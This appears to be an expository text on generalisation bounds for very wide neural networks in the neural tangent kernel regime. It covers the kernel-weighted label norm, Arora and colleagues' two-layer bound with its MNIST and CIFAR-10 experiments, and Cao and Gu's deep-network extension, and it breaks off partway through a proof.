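# Generalisation bounds in the neural tangent kernel regime: how the norm of the target function governs error

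## What are the neural tangent kernel and the RKHS norm?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters. Gradient descent trains it by changing those parameters in small steps that each reduce the error on a set of labelled examples. When the network is very wide, with many neurons in every hidden layer, it behaves almost like a kernel method, an older type of learning algorithm that predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. The similarity measure here is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which the network's architecture determines before training starts. Kernel methods are well understood, so mathematicians can prove results about very wide networks that are much harder to prove about networks in general. These results include upper limits on a trained network's error on new data, which depend on a norm, a measure of the size of a function.

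### Why counting parameters fails

The training error is the average error on the n training examples. The test error is the average error on new examples from the same source, and the generalisation gap is the difference between the two. Researchers estimate the test error on data kept out of training. A generalisation bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on the test error or the gap. It holds with a stated probability, such as 99%, because the training sample may be unrepresentative. A bound is vacuous if it is no better than a limit that holds trivially, such as an error rate of at most 1.

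The classical way to get a generalisation bound is to restrict the class of functions the algorithm can choose from (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*). If the class has low capacity, meaning roughly that it cannot fit arbitrary labels on many points, then on a large enough sample every function in it has a training error close to its test error, so it doesn't matter which one the algorithm picks. But for neural networks, the standard measure of capacity (the VC dimension) grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019, *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*). Once the parameters outnumber the examples, this argument gives no useful bound.

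Experiments suggest that gradient descent is not confined to a small, simple part of the class. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on random labels. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, a small version of the Inception network with 1,649,402 parameters reached 100% training accuracy on the random labels and 9.78% test accuracy, which is chance level. With the true labels, and without weight decay or data augmentation, the same network reached 100% training accuracy and 85.75% test accuracy. Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

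Only the labels changed between the two CIFAR-10 runs, so none of the architecture, the number of parameters or the optimiser can by itself explain why the gap is small on true labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, draws the usual lesson that bounds from the architecture alone are mostly too weak, and that an informative bound has to use something else, such as norms, margins or the geometry of the data. One such norm, constructed below, depends on the labels as well as the inputs.

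### Linearising a network

Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network with parameters θ on input x, and θ₀ for the random values at which training starts. Near θ₀ the first-order Taylor expansion gives

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀),

where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the parameters, a long vector that lists how fast the output changes with each of them. The right-hand side is still a nonlinear function of x, but it is linear in θ. Fitting it to data is ordinary linear regression, with the vector ∇f(x; θ₀) in place of the raw input.

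Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, defined the NTK as the inner product of these gradients at two inputs:

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ) · ∇f(x′; θ).

When gradient descent takes a small step to reduce the error on a training input x′, the prediction at another input x changes by an amount proportional to that error times the kernel value k(x, x′). The two predictions therefore move together when the kernel value is large, and the prediction at x does not change when it is zero.

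In a network of modest size, this kernel depends on the random starting point and changes as θ changes. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the width of the hidden layers goes to infinity, the kernel at initialisation converges to a deterministic function that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial parameters. In this limit, the kernel also stays constant during training. Training in which the parameters move so little that the network stays close to its linearisation is called the kernel regime, or lazy training.

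Why should width freeze the kernel? The common explanation is that in a wide network each weight barely moves. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, argue that this explanation is incomplete, and they have a small example that shows where the real reason lies. Take one hidden layer of m neurons and a single number x as input,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵢ vᵢ σ(wᵢx),

with fixed output weights vᵢ = ±1, a smooth activation function σ and trainable weights wᵢ. The derivative with respect to wᵢ has size about 1/√m. Squaring m such terms and adding them up gives an average over neurons, so the length of the whole gradient stays of order 1 however large m is. Now take second derivatives. Each weight enters only its own neuron, so the matrix of second derivatives is diagonal, and its norm is the largest diagonal entry, not a sum over all of them. That entry is of order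 1/√m. As the network widens, the slope stays and the curvature vanishes.

Each weight moves by about 1/√m, but there are m of them, so their Euclidean distance from the starting point stays of order 1 as m grows. The weights must travel this far because the outputs have to get from their initial values to the labels and the gradient has bounded length. The kernel stays constant because the function is almost linear in the weights over this distance. Liu and colleagues also show that this fails when the output passes through a nonlinear function or the network has one narrow layer in the middle. In those cases the curvature does not shrink relative to the gradient, and the kernel changes however wide the rest of the network is. The kernel regime therefore depends on architecture and scaling as well as size.

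*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) proved that the outputs of a standard fully connected network with width m and a linear output layer differ from those of its linearisation by order 1/√m throughout training. The theorem assumes squared loss, a small enough learning rate and a limiting kernel with no zero eigenvalue on the training data.

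Halverson (2026) objects in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* that, with a frozen kernel, nothing that happens inside the network during training affects the outcome, so the network learns no features, that is, no new internal representation of its inputs. He calls the frozen kernel "a beautiful, tractable toy". The objection is fair if the kernel is meant to describe deep learning in practice, but because the kernel is frozen, we can compute it before training and use it to prove a bound.

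### The norm of a function and the norm of the labels

For training inputs x₁, …, xₙ, the kernel matrix K has entries k(xᵢ, xⱼ). Jacot and colleagues showed that the limiting kernel is positive definite on inputs of unit length if the network has at least one hidden layer and its activation function is not a polynomial. K is therefore invertible when the training inputs are distinct.

A kernel also defines a space of functions, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). Let φ(x) = ∇f(x; θ₀). If the parameters of the linearised network move by a vector w, its output changes by g(x) = w · φ(x). The RKHS consists of all functions g produced by some w of finite length. The RKHS norm of g, written ‖g‖, is the length of the shortest w that produces it. In the kernel regime, the norm is therefore the least distance the parameters must travel from initialisation to add g to the output. At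 infinite width, w has infinitely many entries, but the definition carries over.

Some functions are cheap under this measure and some are expensive. For any two inputs,

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ ‖g‖ · √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)).

The square root is the distance between φ(x) and φ(x′). A function that takes very different values at two inputs with nearly the same gradient vector must have a large norm.

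Suppose next that the network's initial output is zero or negligible, and that there are more parameters than examples. Infinitely many vectors w then satisfy w · φ(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every training example. Gradient descent on the squared loss finds the shortest one if w starts at zero. Each step adds to w a combination of φ(x₁), …, φ(xₙ), so w stays in the span of those n vectors. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, prove that exactly one minimiser of the squared loss lies in this span and that it is the shortest of all minimisers. Every other minimiser has an added component perpendicular to every φ(xᵢ), which increases its length without changing any training prediction.

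The length of this solution follows in two lines. Write w = Σᵢ αᵢφ(xᵢ). The predictions on the training inputs are the entries of Kα, so fitting the labels exactly means Kα = y, or α = K⁻¹y. The squared length is then

‖w‖² = αᵀKα = yᵀK⁻¹KK⁻¹y = yᵀK⁻¹y.

The resulting function, Σᵢ αᵢk(x, xᵢ), is the minimum-norm interpolant, meaning that it has the smallest norm of all functions in the RKHS that pass exactly through the training data. Its squared norm is yᵀK⁻¹y, which we call the kernel-weighted label norm. We can compute it from the inputs, the labels and the kernel's formula without training a network.

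### From a norm to a bound

To turn a norm into a statement about test error one needs a measure of how flexible a class of functions is on the sample at hand. The Rademacher complexity of a class G is

R(G) = E[ max over g in G of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ],

where the σᵢ are independent random signs, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and E is the average over them. It measures how well the best function in the class can match pure noise. The experiment of Zhang and colleagues comes close to measuring it directly: since their networks fit random labels, the complexity of the whole class is near 1, the largest value possible for functions between −1 and 1, and any bound built on it is vacuous.

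The link between complexity and test error comes from comparing the training sample with a hypothetical fresh sample of the same size. The question is whether some function in the class can do well on the first sample and badly on the second. Both samples come from the same source, so swapping the i-th training example with the i-th fresh one according to a coin toss for each i doesn't change any probabilities. The difference between the two errors can therefore be written as a sum with random signs. If no function in the class correlates much with random signs, then, except with small probability, no function in the class has a low training error and a much higher test error. In the standard form of the result, for a loss that changes no faster than the prediction does, the test error is at most the training error plus twice the complexity, plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n.

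Now let the class be all functions in the RKHS with norm at most B. The best match to a given set of signs σ is B√(σᵀKσ)/n, and its average over random signs is at most B√(tr K)/n, where tr K is the sum of the diagonal entries of K. If every diagonal entry is 1/2, as for the kernel in the example below, this bound equals B/√(2n), which does not depend on the number of parameters. The minimum-norm interpolant lies in the class with B² = yᵀK⁻¹y, which gives a bound proportional to √(yᵀK⁻¹y/n). The theorem that Arora and colleagues proved for networks has the same form.

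B has to be chosen before one sees the labels. The classical remedy, which Sterkenburg and colleagues also describe, is to take a sequence of nested classes, here balls of growing radius, and accept a slightly looser bound that holds for all of them together. They object to many recent explanations of deep learning because these appeal to the low norm of an individual model, and no theorem connects that property to good generalisation. The objection has less force in the kernel regime, because the guarantee applies to a whole ball of functions, and the labels only determine which ball is needed. Whether real labels fit inside a small ball is an empirical question that the theorem does not answer.

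The norm also means little apart from its kernel. Zhang and colleagues solved Kα = y directly on the MNIST handwritten digits and got a test error of 1.2% with no regularisation. Applying a wavelet transform to the images, which amounts to changing the kernel, lowered the error to 0.6% but raised the norm from about 220 to 390. They concluded that the minimum norm "is not predictive of generalization performance". That is right for comparisons between kernels, where the bound also depends on the diagonal of K, which may change too. It does not rule out using the norm to compare two labellings of the same inputs under one kernel, which is the comparison needed for the random-label puzzle.

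### An example with two inputs

Arora and colleagues study a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons (a ReLU passes on a positive input and outputs zero otherwise) in which only the first layer trains. The gradient with respect to a neuron's weights is, up to sign and scale, the input x itself if the neuron is active and zero if it is not. The kernel is therefore x·x′ times the fraction of neurons that are active on both inputs. For Gaussian weights and inputs of unit length that fraction is (π − arccos x·x′)/(2π), so

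k(x, x′) = x·x′ (π − arccos x·x′)/(2π).

Two unit inputs with x·x′ = 0.9 are about 26 degrees apart. Each has kernel value 0.5 with itself. About 42.8% of neurons are active on both, so the kernel value between them is 0.9 × 0.428, or about 0.385. The resulting kernel matrix has eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 0.885 and 0.115. The kernel-weighted label norm is 2/0.885, or about 2.3, for labels (1, 1), and 2/0.115, or about 17.5, for labels (1, −1).

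The inequality for |g(x) − g(x′)| gives the same answer. The distance between the two gradient vectors is √(0.5 + 0.5 − 0.77), about 0.48, and opposite labels require the function to change by 2 over that distance. Its norm must be at least 2/0.48, or about 4.2, whose square is 17.5 before rounding. The cost of opposite labels depends heavily on how close the inputs are:

| x·x′ | k(x, x′) | yᵀK⁻¹y, equal labels | yᵀK⁻¹y, opposite labels |
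|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.385 | 2.3 | 17.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.473 | 2.1 | 73 |

When the two inputs are orthogonal, the kernel between them is zero, and fitting any labelling requires a squared RKHS norm of 4. As the inputs approach each other, the squared norm falls modestly for equal labels and grows without limit for opposite labels. At x·x′ = 0.9 it is 2.3 for equal labels and 17.5 for opposite labels, so labels chosen by coin toss require about 9.9 on average, more than four times as much as equal labels.

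## How does the bound of Arora and co-authors for two-layer networks work?

For a kernel method, proving the √(yᵀK⁻¹y/n) bound takes little more than linear algebra. The proof is harder for a real network, which has a finite number of neurons and is only approximately linear in its weights. Arora and colleagues proved the bound for such a network trained by ordinary gradient descent. Most of their proof shows that the departures from linearity are small.

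### The network and the theorem

The network has one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons and a single number as output:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ max(0, wᵣ·x).

Each output weight aᵣ is fixed at +1 or −1, chosen at random with equal probability. Training changes only the first-layer weight vectors wᵣ, which start at Gaussian random values with standard deviation κ, a small number that sets the size of the network's initial output. Full-batch gradient descent, which uses all n examples at every step, minimises half the sum of squared errors, ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². Every input has length 1 and every label lies between −1 and 1. The kernel matrix H∞ is the one from the two-input example, extended to n inputs.

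The generalisation theorem (Theorem 5.1 in the paper) holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the random initialisation and the training sample:

test loss ≤ √(2yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y/n) + O(√(log(n/(λ₀δ))/n)).

Here λ₀ is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of H∞, and O(·) omits a constant factor. The first term is the leading one and depends on the labels. The second is almost the same for any labels and shrinks as n grows.

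The conditions on the data are mild. The training examples must be drawn independently from one distribution, and with probability at least 1 − δ/3 the smallest eigenvalue of H∞ must be at least λ₀, for some λ₀ > 0. Without the eigenvalue condition, the network might be unable to fit the labels. The smallest eigenvalue is positive whenever no two training inputs are parallel, but it can be tiny. With two inputs, it falls from 0.5 when they are orthogonal to 0.027 when x·x′ = 0.99, and a large sample usually contains some close pairs. Because λ₀ appears only inside a logarithm in the bound, a small value loosens the bound only slightly, but it has a much larger effect on the width and training time required.

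The conditions on the network are much stricter. The initial scale κ must be at most of order λ₀δ/n. The width m must be at least κ⁻² times a polynomial in n, 1/λ₀ and 1/δ, which is far larger than the width of practical networks. The learning rate η must be at most of order λ₀/n², and training must last at least on the order of log(n/δ)/(ηλ₀) steps, by which time the training error is close to zero.

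The test loss can be any function of prediction and label that takes values between 0 and 1, equals zero when the two agree, and changes no faster than the prediction does (the 1-Lipschitz condition). One example is the absolute error, capped at 1. The test loss can differ from the squared error that training minimises.

For labels of ±1, one usually wants the error rate, the share of new inputs on which f(x) has the wrong sign. The error rate isn't a permitted loss, because it jumps from 0 to 1 as the prediction crosses zero. Arora and colleagues use the ramp loss instead, which is 1 when the sign is wrong, falls linearly to 0 as y·f(x) rises from 0 to 1, and stays at 0 after that. The ramp loss meets the conditions and is never below the error rate, so the bound also holds for the error rate.

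### Why random labels train more slowly

The proof starts with the predictions on the training inputs. Write u(t) for the vector of these n predictions after t steps. If the network were exactly linear in its weights with kernel matrix H∞, each step of gradient descent would change the residual, the gap between predictions and labels, by the rule

u(t+1) − y = (I − ηH∞)(u(t) − y),

where I is the identity matrix. Let v₁, …, vₙ be the eigenvectors of H∞ and λ₁, …, λₙ their eigenvalues. The rule acts on each eigenvector separately, so the part of the residual that lies along vᵢ shrinks by the factor 1 − ηλᵢ at every step and does not affect the other parts. *Theory of Deep Learning*, a textbook that presents the same argument with infinitely small steps, has the component along vᵢ decay as exp(−λᵢt).

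If the network's output starts at zero, the initial residual has the same size as the labels. After t steps its length is therefore

‖y − u(t)‖ = √( Σᵢ (1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵗ (vᵢ·y)² ).

Arora and colleagues proved that the real network follows this formula to within any chosen error ε if it is wide enough and its initial weights are small enough (Theorem 4.1). Du and colleagues showed in 2018 that each step multiplies the squared loss by at most 1 − ηλ₀/2. That guarantee is the same for all labels, so it cannot explain why some are easier to fit. In the newer formula, the network fits labels faster when their large components are along the top eigenvectors than when they are along the bottom ones.

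For example, two training inputs with x·x′ = 0.9 give an eigenvalue of 0.885 for equal labels and 0.115 for opposite labels. At a learning rate of 0.1, the linear rule reduces the residual to 1% of its initial size in about 50 steps for equal labels and about 400 for opposite ones. Random labels on a large sample have components of similar size along all the eigenvectors, including many with small eigenvalues, so part of the residual shrinks slowly.

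The proof must still show that the real network follows the linear rule closely enough. For a smooth activation function, a very small change in each weight is sufficient. The ReLU's slope jumps at zero, so the proof instead has to count the neurons that switch on or off. Each entry of the finite network's kernel matrix depends on the weights only through the share of neurons active on both of the entry's inputs, so the matrix can change only when some neuron switches on or off for some training input.

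The share of neurons that can switch on or off during training shrinks as the network gets wider. Each gradient step moves one neuron's weights by an amount proportional to 1/√m times the current residual. The residuals shrink geometrically, so their sum is finite, and no neuron moves further than a distance ρ of order n/(λ₀√(mδ)). A neuron can switch on input xᵢ only if wᵣ·xᵢ was within ρ of zero at the start. The starting value of wᵣ·xᵢ is Gaussian with standard deviation κ, so the probability of this is at most about 0.8ρ/κ. Making the network 100 times as wide reduces this bound to a tenth. The starting kernel matrix also gets closer to H∞ as the width grows, because each of its entries is an average over m independent neurons.

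This calculation also explains the factor κ⁻² in the width condition. A small κ keeps the initial output close to zero, as the formula for the residual requires. But it also puts every neuron close to its switching point, so the network must be wider to compensate by reducing ρ.

### How far the weights travel

The same formula gives the distance between the final weights and the initial ones. If the gradient vectors φ(x₁), …, φ(xₙ) are the columns of a matrix Z, then ZᵀZ is the kernel matrix H. Under the linear rule, step t moves the weights by ηZ(I − ηH)ᵗy. The steps form a geometric series, and since η Σₜ (I − ηH)ᵗ = H⁻¹, the total displacement is ZH⁻¹y. This is the minimum-norm solution again, so its squared length is the kernel-weighted label norm, yᵀH⁻¹y.

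The sum over steps also shows why the weights must move far to fit hard labels. Along an eigenvector v with eigenvalue λ, each step moves the weights by η√λ times the remaining residual. The steps add up to 1/(ηλ) times the length of the first, so the total distance is |v·y|/√λ. As λ shrinks, the steps get shorter, but the number of steps grows faster than their length falls.

For the real network, Arora and colleagues proved that the distance is at most √(yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y) plus two error terms. The first has order nκ/(λ₀δ) and arises because the initial output is not exactly zero; the condition on κ keeps it below a constant. The second comes from the finite width and goes to zero as m grows.

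A new proof was needed because the limit ρ on the movement of each neuron, already known from the work of Du and colleagues, gives far too loose a limit on the total distance. If each of m neurons moves by at most ρ, the total distance is at most ρ√m, which has order n/(λ₀√δ). This limit does not depend on the width either, but it is the same for all labels. The next step of the proof divides the distance by √(2n), so the result would be of order √n/λ₀, which grows with the sample size. Only an estimate of how the neurons move together, and in which directions, gives a useful limit.

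### From distance to test error

The third step bounds how well networks near the initial weights can fit random signs. It considers the class of all networks whose weights are within a total distance B of their initial values, with each neuron's weights within ρ of theirs. Few neurons switch in any of these networks, so each network is nearly the initial network plus a linear function w·φ(x), where w is the displacement of the weights. The initial network is the same for the whole class, so its contribution averages to zero over random signs.

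The linear functions form a ball of radius B in the kernel's function space, so the earlier bound of B√(tr K)/n on the Rademacher complexity applies. For a finite network, each diagonal entry of the kernel matrix is the share of neurons active on the corresponding input, which is close to one half with random initial weights. The trace is therefore about n/2, and the complexity of the class is at most about B/√(2n).

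The corrections for switching neurons have order ρ²√m/κ and ρ. Both vanish as the network widens, because ρ is proportional to 1/√m.

The width m does not appear in the bound. A network with 10,000 neurons has ten times as many directions in which to move as one with 1,000, but the gradient vectors have about the same length at any width, so moving the weights by a distance B changes the predictions by no more in the wider network. The distance the weights need to travel depends on H∞ and the labels, which don't involve m. Extra neurons only make the approximations better.

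Since B depends on the labels, the last step uses nested classes. Arora and colleagues apply the complexity bound to all whole-number distances B = 1, 2, 3, … at once, up to a maximum of order √(n/λ₀), which is enough for any labels. They then use the smallest class that contains the trained network. Requiring all these bounds to hold at once introduces the factor log(n/(λ₀δ)) in the second term of the theorem. After enough training steps, the training loss is at most 1/√n. The test loss is at most the training loss plus twice the complexity plus the sampling term. Doubling the main term of the complexity bound, √(yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y/(2n)), gives the theorem's leading term, √(2yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y/n).

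The proof divides the failure probability δ equally among three events: the sample produces a kernel matrix with too small an eigenvalue, the random initial weights are unusual, and the sample is unrepresentative of the data distribution.

### How large the leading term can be

For labels of ±1, the eigenvalues of H∞ limit how small or large the bound's leading term can be. Every diagonal entry of H∞ is 1/2, so the eigenvalues add up to n/2 and none can exceed n/2. The kernel-weighted label norm is therefore at least 2. It is at most n/λ₀, which it reaches when the labels lie along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ₀. The leading term then lies between 2/√n and √(2/λ₀). With 10,000 examples, the lower end is 0.02. The upper end is at least 2 for any number of examples, because λ₀ cannot be larger than the average eigenvalue of 1/2.

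*On Learning Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2019) criticises the bound because its scaling with the sample size is unclear. If the labels may lie along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, the leading term need not go to zero as n grows. The criticism is correct, but any valid bound that covers all labels must have this property. If a coin toss decides every label, no method can predict new labels better than chance, however many examples it has seen. The theorem is consistent with this. Averaged over coin tosses, yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y equals Σᵢ 1/λᵢ, which is at least 2n when the eigenvalues average 1/2. The leading term is then typically 2 or more, and the bound is vacuous.

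The criticism does show that the theorem alone does not give a rate at which the bound shrinks as the number of samples n grows. To get one, we need an assumption about how the labels are generated. If they are a linear function of the input, for example, the label norm stays below a constant and the leading term falls as 1/√n.

### The experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Arora and colleagues tested whether real labels are closer to the easy end of this range or to random labels. They used the first two classes of MNIST, the handwritten digits 0 and 1, and the first two of CIFAR-10, aeroplanes and cars. Each dataset had 10,000 training images and 2,000 validation images. They labelled one class +1 and the other −1, and scaled every image to length 1. The network had 10,000 hidden neurons, which gives about 31 million trainable weights on CIFAR-10, where each image consists of 3,072 numbers.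 They set κ to 0.01 and the learning rate to 0.001, and trained with full-batch gradient descent until the squared loss converged.

These settings are well outside the theorem's conditions. With 10,000 examples, the theorem requires κ to be below the order of 10⁻⁴, even before the factors λ₀ and δ reduce it further, and the network to be far wider. The experiments test whether the label norm is informative in a setting where the proof gives no guarantee.

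In one experiment, Arora and colleagues compared three sets of labels on the same images: the true labels, random labels, and a worst case in which the label vector was the eigenvector of H∞ with the smallest eigenvalue. The eigenvalues fall off quickly. The true labels have their large components along the top eigenvectors, while random labels have components of roughly equal size along all of them. As predicted, the network fitted the true labels faster than the random ones and was extremely slow on the worst case. The results were similar on both datasets.

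This is good evidence for the mechanism, since the eigenvectors are computed from the images without the labels. A top eigenvector assigns similar values to images that are similar under the kernel, as (1, 1) does in the two-input example. Two classes of objects tend to look different, so the vector of class labels is close to such a vector. The result also broadly explains the slower training on random labels that Zhang and colleagues had observed. The slowdown in their experiments was only a small constant factor, but they used a different architecture and training procedure, so the theorem's formula need not match it.

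Arora and colleagues also compared the leading term with the error after training. They replaced a growing share of the training and test labels with random ones, trained the network for each share, and measured its classification error and absolute error on the test data. The leading term rose with the share of random labels, and its curve nearly matched the trend of the error on both datasets.

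The agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because both curves had to rise. If a share p of the test labels are set by coin toss, every classifier has a test error of at least about p/2, so the error must approach 50% as p approaches 1. The label norm must also rise if it is smaller for the true labels than for random ones, because its expected value is (1 − p)² times its value for the true labels plus 1 − (1 − p)² times its average for random labels. The experiment does show that the norm is much smaller for the true labels on real images, and that the bound and the error rise together at intermediate values of p. But each comparison is between labellings of the same images under one kernel, so the experiment does not test whether the leading term can rank two architectures or two datasets.

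### What earlier bounds needed

Most of the bounds available in 2019 for networks with more parameters than training examples depended on the trained weights. Some used the norms of the weight matrices, some used how far the trained network could be compressed, and some used the PAC-Bayes method, which compares a distribution over trained weights with one chosen beforehand. PAC-Bayes bounds could be non-vacuous, as Dziugaite and Roy had shown for MNIST and Zhou and colleagues for ImageNet. But bounds that depended on the trained weights could be computed only after training, so they could not be used to predict beforehand whether a network would generalise.

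Norm-based bounds can also be extremely loose. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, trained a two-layer network with 400 hidden neurons on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs. A 2017 norm-based bound, computed from the trained weights, came to 12,557.3, which is uninformative because the loss never exceeds 1.

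The leading term in Arora and colleagues' bound depends only on the images and labels, so it can show before training that one set of labels is easier to learn than another. Zhang and colleagues had to train networks to see this difference. However, the bound assumes a fixed kernel, so it doesn't improve with anything the hidden layer might learn from the data.

Chen and colleagues go the other way. Their kernel adds up the products of loss gradients along the whole course of training, so it adapts to the data, but one has to train the network to compute it. On the cat and dog images, their bound followed the generalisation gap and rose with the share of random labels. When they apply it to regression with a fixed kernel and weights that start at zero, the main term reduces to

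(1/n) · √K_max · √(yᵀK⁻¹y) · ‖y‖,

where K_max is the largest diagonal entry of the kernel matrix. For labels of ±1 the length ‖y‖ is √n, so this is the same √(yᵀK⁻¹y/n) up to a constant. The quantity is thus not peculiar to one method of proof.

Other results from the same period didn't need the trained weights but made assumptions about the data. In 2018 Li and Liang proved in *Learning Overparameterized Neural Networks via Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Data* that a wide two-layer ReLU network reaches a small test error when the data come from a mixture of well-separated distributions. Other proofs assumed that some small, unknown network has a low error on the data, and that the sample is large enough to learn that network. Arora and colleagues point out that this is hard to verify from data, even after training the larger network. In some of this work the required sample size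 also grew slowly with the width.

The theorem of Arora and co-authors holds for any labels, and the number of samples it requires does not depend on the network's width. If the labels are hard to learn, the bound is large, and a user can see this by computing it from the data. The smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix can also be computed.

The theorem also improved on stability arguments, which limit how much the trained network changes when one training example changes. In 2019 the general stability bounds became vacuous after many passes through the data, while the bound of Arora and colleagues holds however long training continues after the minimum number of steps. Stability arguments have since given faster rates. Arguments based on Rademacher complexity usually give a rate of 1/√n. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) describes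 later stability bounds of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, for sufficiently wide networks with smooth activation functions, and a newer result by Lei and colleagues that reaches the same order for shallow ReLU networks. Halving the bound takes four times as many examples at a rate of 1/√n, but only twice as many at 1/n.

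## How did Cao and Gu extend the bound to deep networks?

The theorem of Arora and colleagues covers networks with one hidden layer, in which training changes only that layer's weights. Cao and Gu (2019), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks*, proved a bound of almost the same form for ReLU networks of any depth, in which training changes every weight. They also used a different training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, which allowed a very different proof in which each training example is used as a test example just before the network learns from it.

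### The network and the algorithm

The network is

f(x) = √m · W_L σ(W_{L−1} ⋯ σ(W₁x)),

where σ is the ReLU, applied to each neuron, and W₁, …, W_L are the weight matrices. The depth L counts these matrices, so a network with one hidden layer has L = 2. Every hidden layer has m neurons. The weights start at Gaussian random values, with variance 2/m in the hidden layers and 1/m in the last. A ReLU sets about half of its inputs to zero, and the 2 makes up for this, so the signal keeps about the same length from layer to layer. Without it, the kernel would depend exponentially on the depth.

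Inputs have length 1 and labels are ±1. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, ℓ(z) = log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = y·f(x) is the margin, which is positive when the prediction has the right sign. The loss is about 0.69 at a margin of zero and approaches zero as the margin grows. The argument also works for most other convex losses with bounded slope, such as the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z).

The algorithm is one-pass stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step it draws a new example and takes one gradient step on the loss for that example alone, so after n steps it has used each of the n examples once. It then picks one of the n networks from the run, W⁽¹⁾, …, W⁽ⁿ⁾, at random, so the theorem bounds the average error over the run. In practice people usually go through the data many times and keep the last network, and the theorem doesn't cover either choice.

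### The reference class and the theorem

Cao and Gu measure how hard the data are by how well a simpler model can fit them. The simpler model is the linearisation of the network at its random starting point. They call it the neural tangent random feature (NTRF) model, because the entries of the gradient act as fixed, randomly generated features and only their coefficients vary. Write f₀ for the initial network. The class of radius R is

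F(R) = { f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x) · W : each layer of W has length at most R/√m }.

The radius R/√m is tiny in a wide network, but the gradient under this scaling has length of order √m, so the two factors cancel. The class contains every change to the initial output with norm up to R in the RKHS of the kernel ∇f₀(x)·∇f₀(x′)/m, and none with norm above R√L. It is therefore nearly the same as the ball of functions in the two-layer proof, but with all layers included.

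Theorem 3.3 holds for any R > 0 and any δ up to 1/e, if the width exceeds a threshold that grows with n, R and L and the step size is of order R/(m√n). With probability at least 1 − δ, the average classification error satisfies

error ≤ min over f in F(R) of (4/n) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ f(xᵢ)) + O( LR/√n + √(log(1/δ)/n) ).

The probability in the theorem is over the random initial weights, but the proof also needs a sample that is not too unusual. The factor of 4 converts cross-entropy into classification error. A factor of 1.45 would be enough, since the loss is at least 0.69 whenever the network's output has the wrong sign.

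Increasing the radius R lowers the training loss of the class but raises the term LR/√n. At R = 0 the class contains only the untrained network, whose average loss is about 0.8, so the bound is above 3 and vacuous. For five layers and 10,000 examples, LR/√n reaches 1 at R = 20, even before the constant that O(·) omits. The bound is therefore useful only if the average loss is under 0.25 at a radius well below 20. If all examples had the same margin, that margin would have to be at least 1.26. The step size depends on R, so one must choose the radius before training.

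Suppose that an infinitely wide one-hidden-layer ReLU model with random hidden weights and bounded coefficients separates the two classes with a margin of at least γ on every input. Cao and Gu show that a radius R of order 2ᴸ/γ, up to logarithmic factors, is enough. The error is then at most of order 2ᴸ/(γ√n), so reaching an error of ε takes about 4ᴸ/(γ²ε²) examples, and each extra layer multiplies this number by four. In an earlier analysis of theirs, the number was proportional to 1/ε⁴. Reducing the error from 10% to 1% takes 100 times as many examples under the new bound, compared with 10,000 times as many under the old one.

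### From near-linearity to a bound on the total loss

The proof first shows that the deep network is almost linear in its weights near the starting point. This is harder to show than in the two-layer case because a change in one layer alters the inputs of all later layers. If each layer moves by at most ω, the share of neurons that switch on or off in any layer is at most of order Lω^(2/3). The error of the linear approximation grows as the square root of this share. At the relevant distance, ω = R/√m, the output error is of order m^(−1/6), ignoring R, L and logarithms. Halving this error requires a network 64 times as wide, which is one reason the theorem's width threshold is high.

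The loss is then almost convex. A convex function lies above all its tangents, and a convex function of a linear function is convex. Write Lᵢ(W) for the loss on example i of the network with weights W. For any two sets of weights W and W* close to the start,

Lᵢ(W*) ≥ Lᵢ(W) + ∇Lᵢ(W) · (W* − W) − ε,

where ε is small if the network is wide. The standard analysis of gradient descent on convex functions now applies with a small correction. Let W* be any weights with each layer within R/√m of the start, and let η be the step size. Expanding the square gives

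‖W⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ − W*‖² = ‖W⁽ⁱ⁾ − W*‖² − 2η ∇Lᵢ(W⁽ⁱ⁾) · (W⁽ⁱ⁾ − W*) + η²‖∇Lᵢ(W⁽ⁱ⁾)‖².

Suppose the current network does clearly worse than W* on example i. Near-convexity then makes the middle term large and negative, so the step brings the weights closer to W*. The distance cannot fall below zero, so this cannot happen too often. Summing over the n steps gives

Σᵢ Lᵢ(W⁽ⁱ⁾) ≤ Σᵢ Lᵢ(W*) + LR²/(2ηm) + O(ηLmn) + nε.

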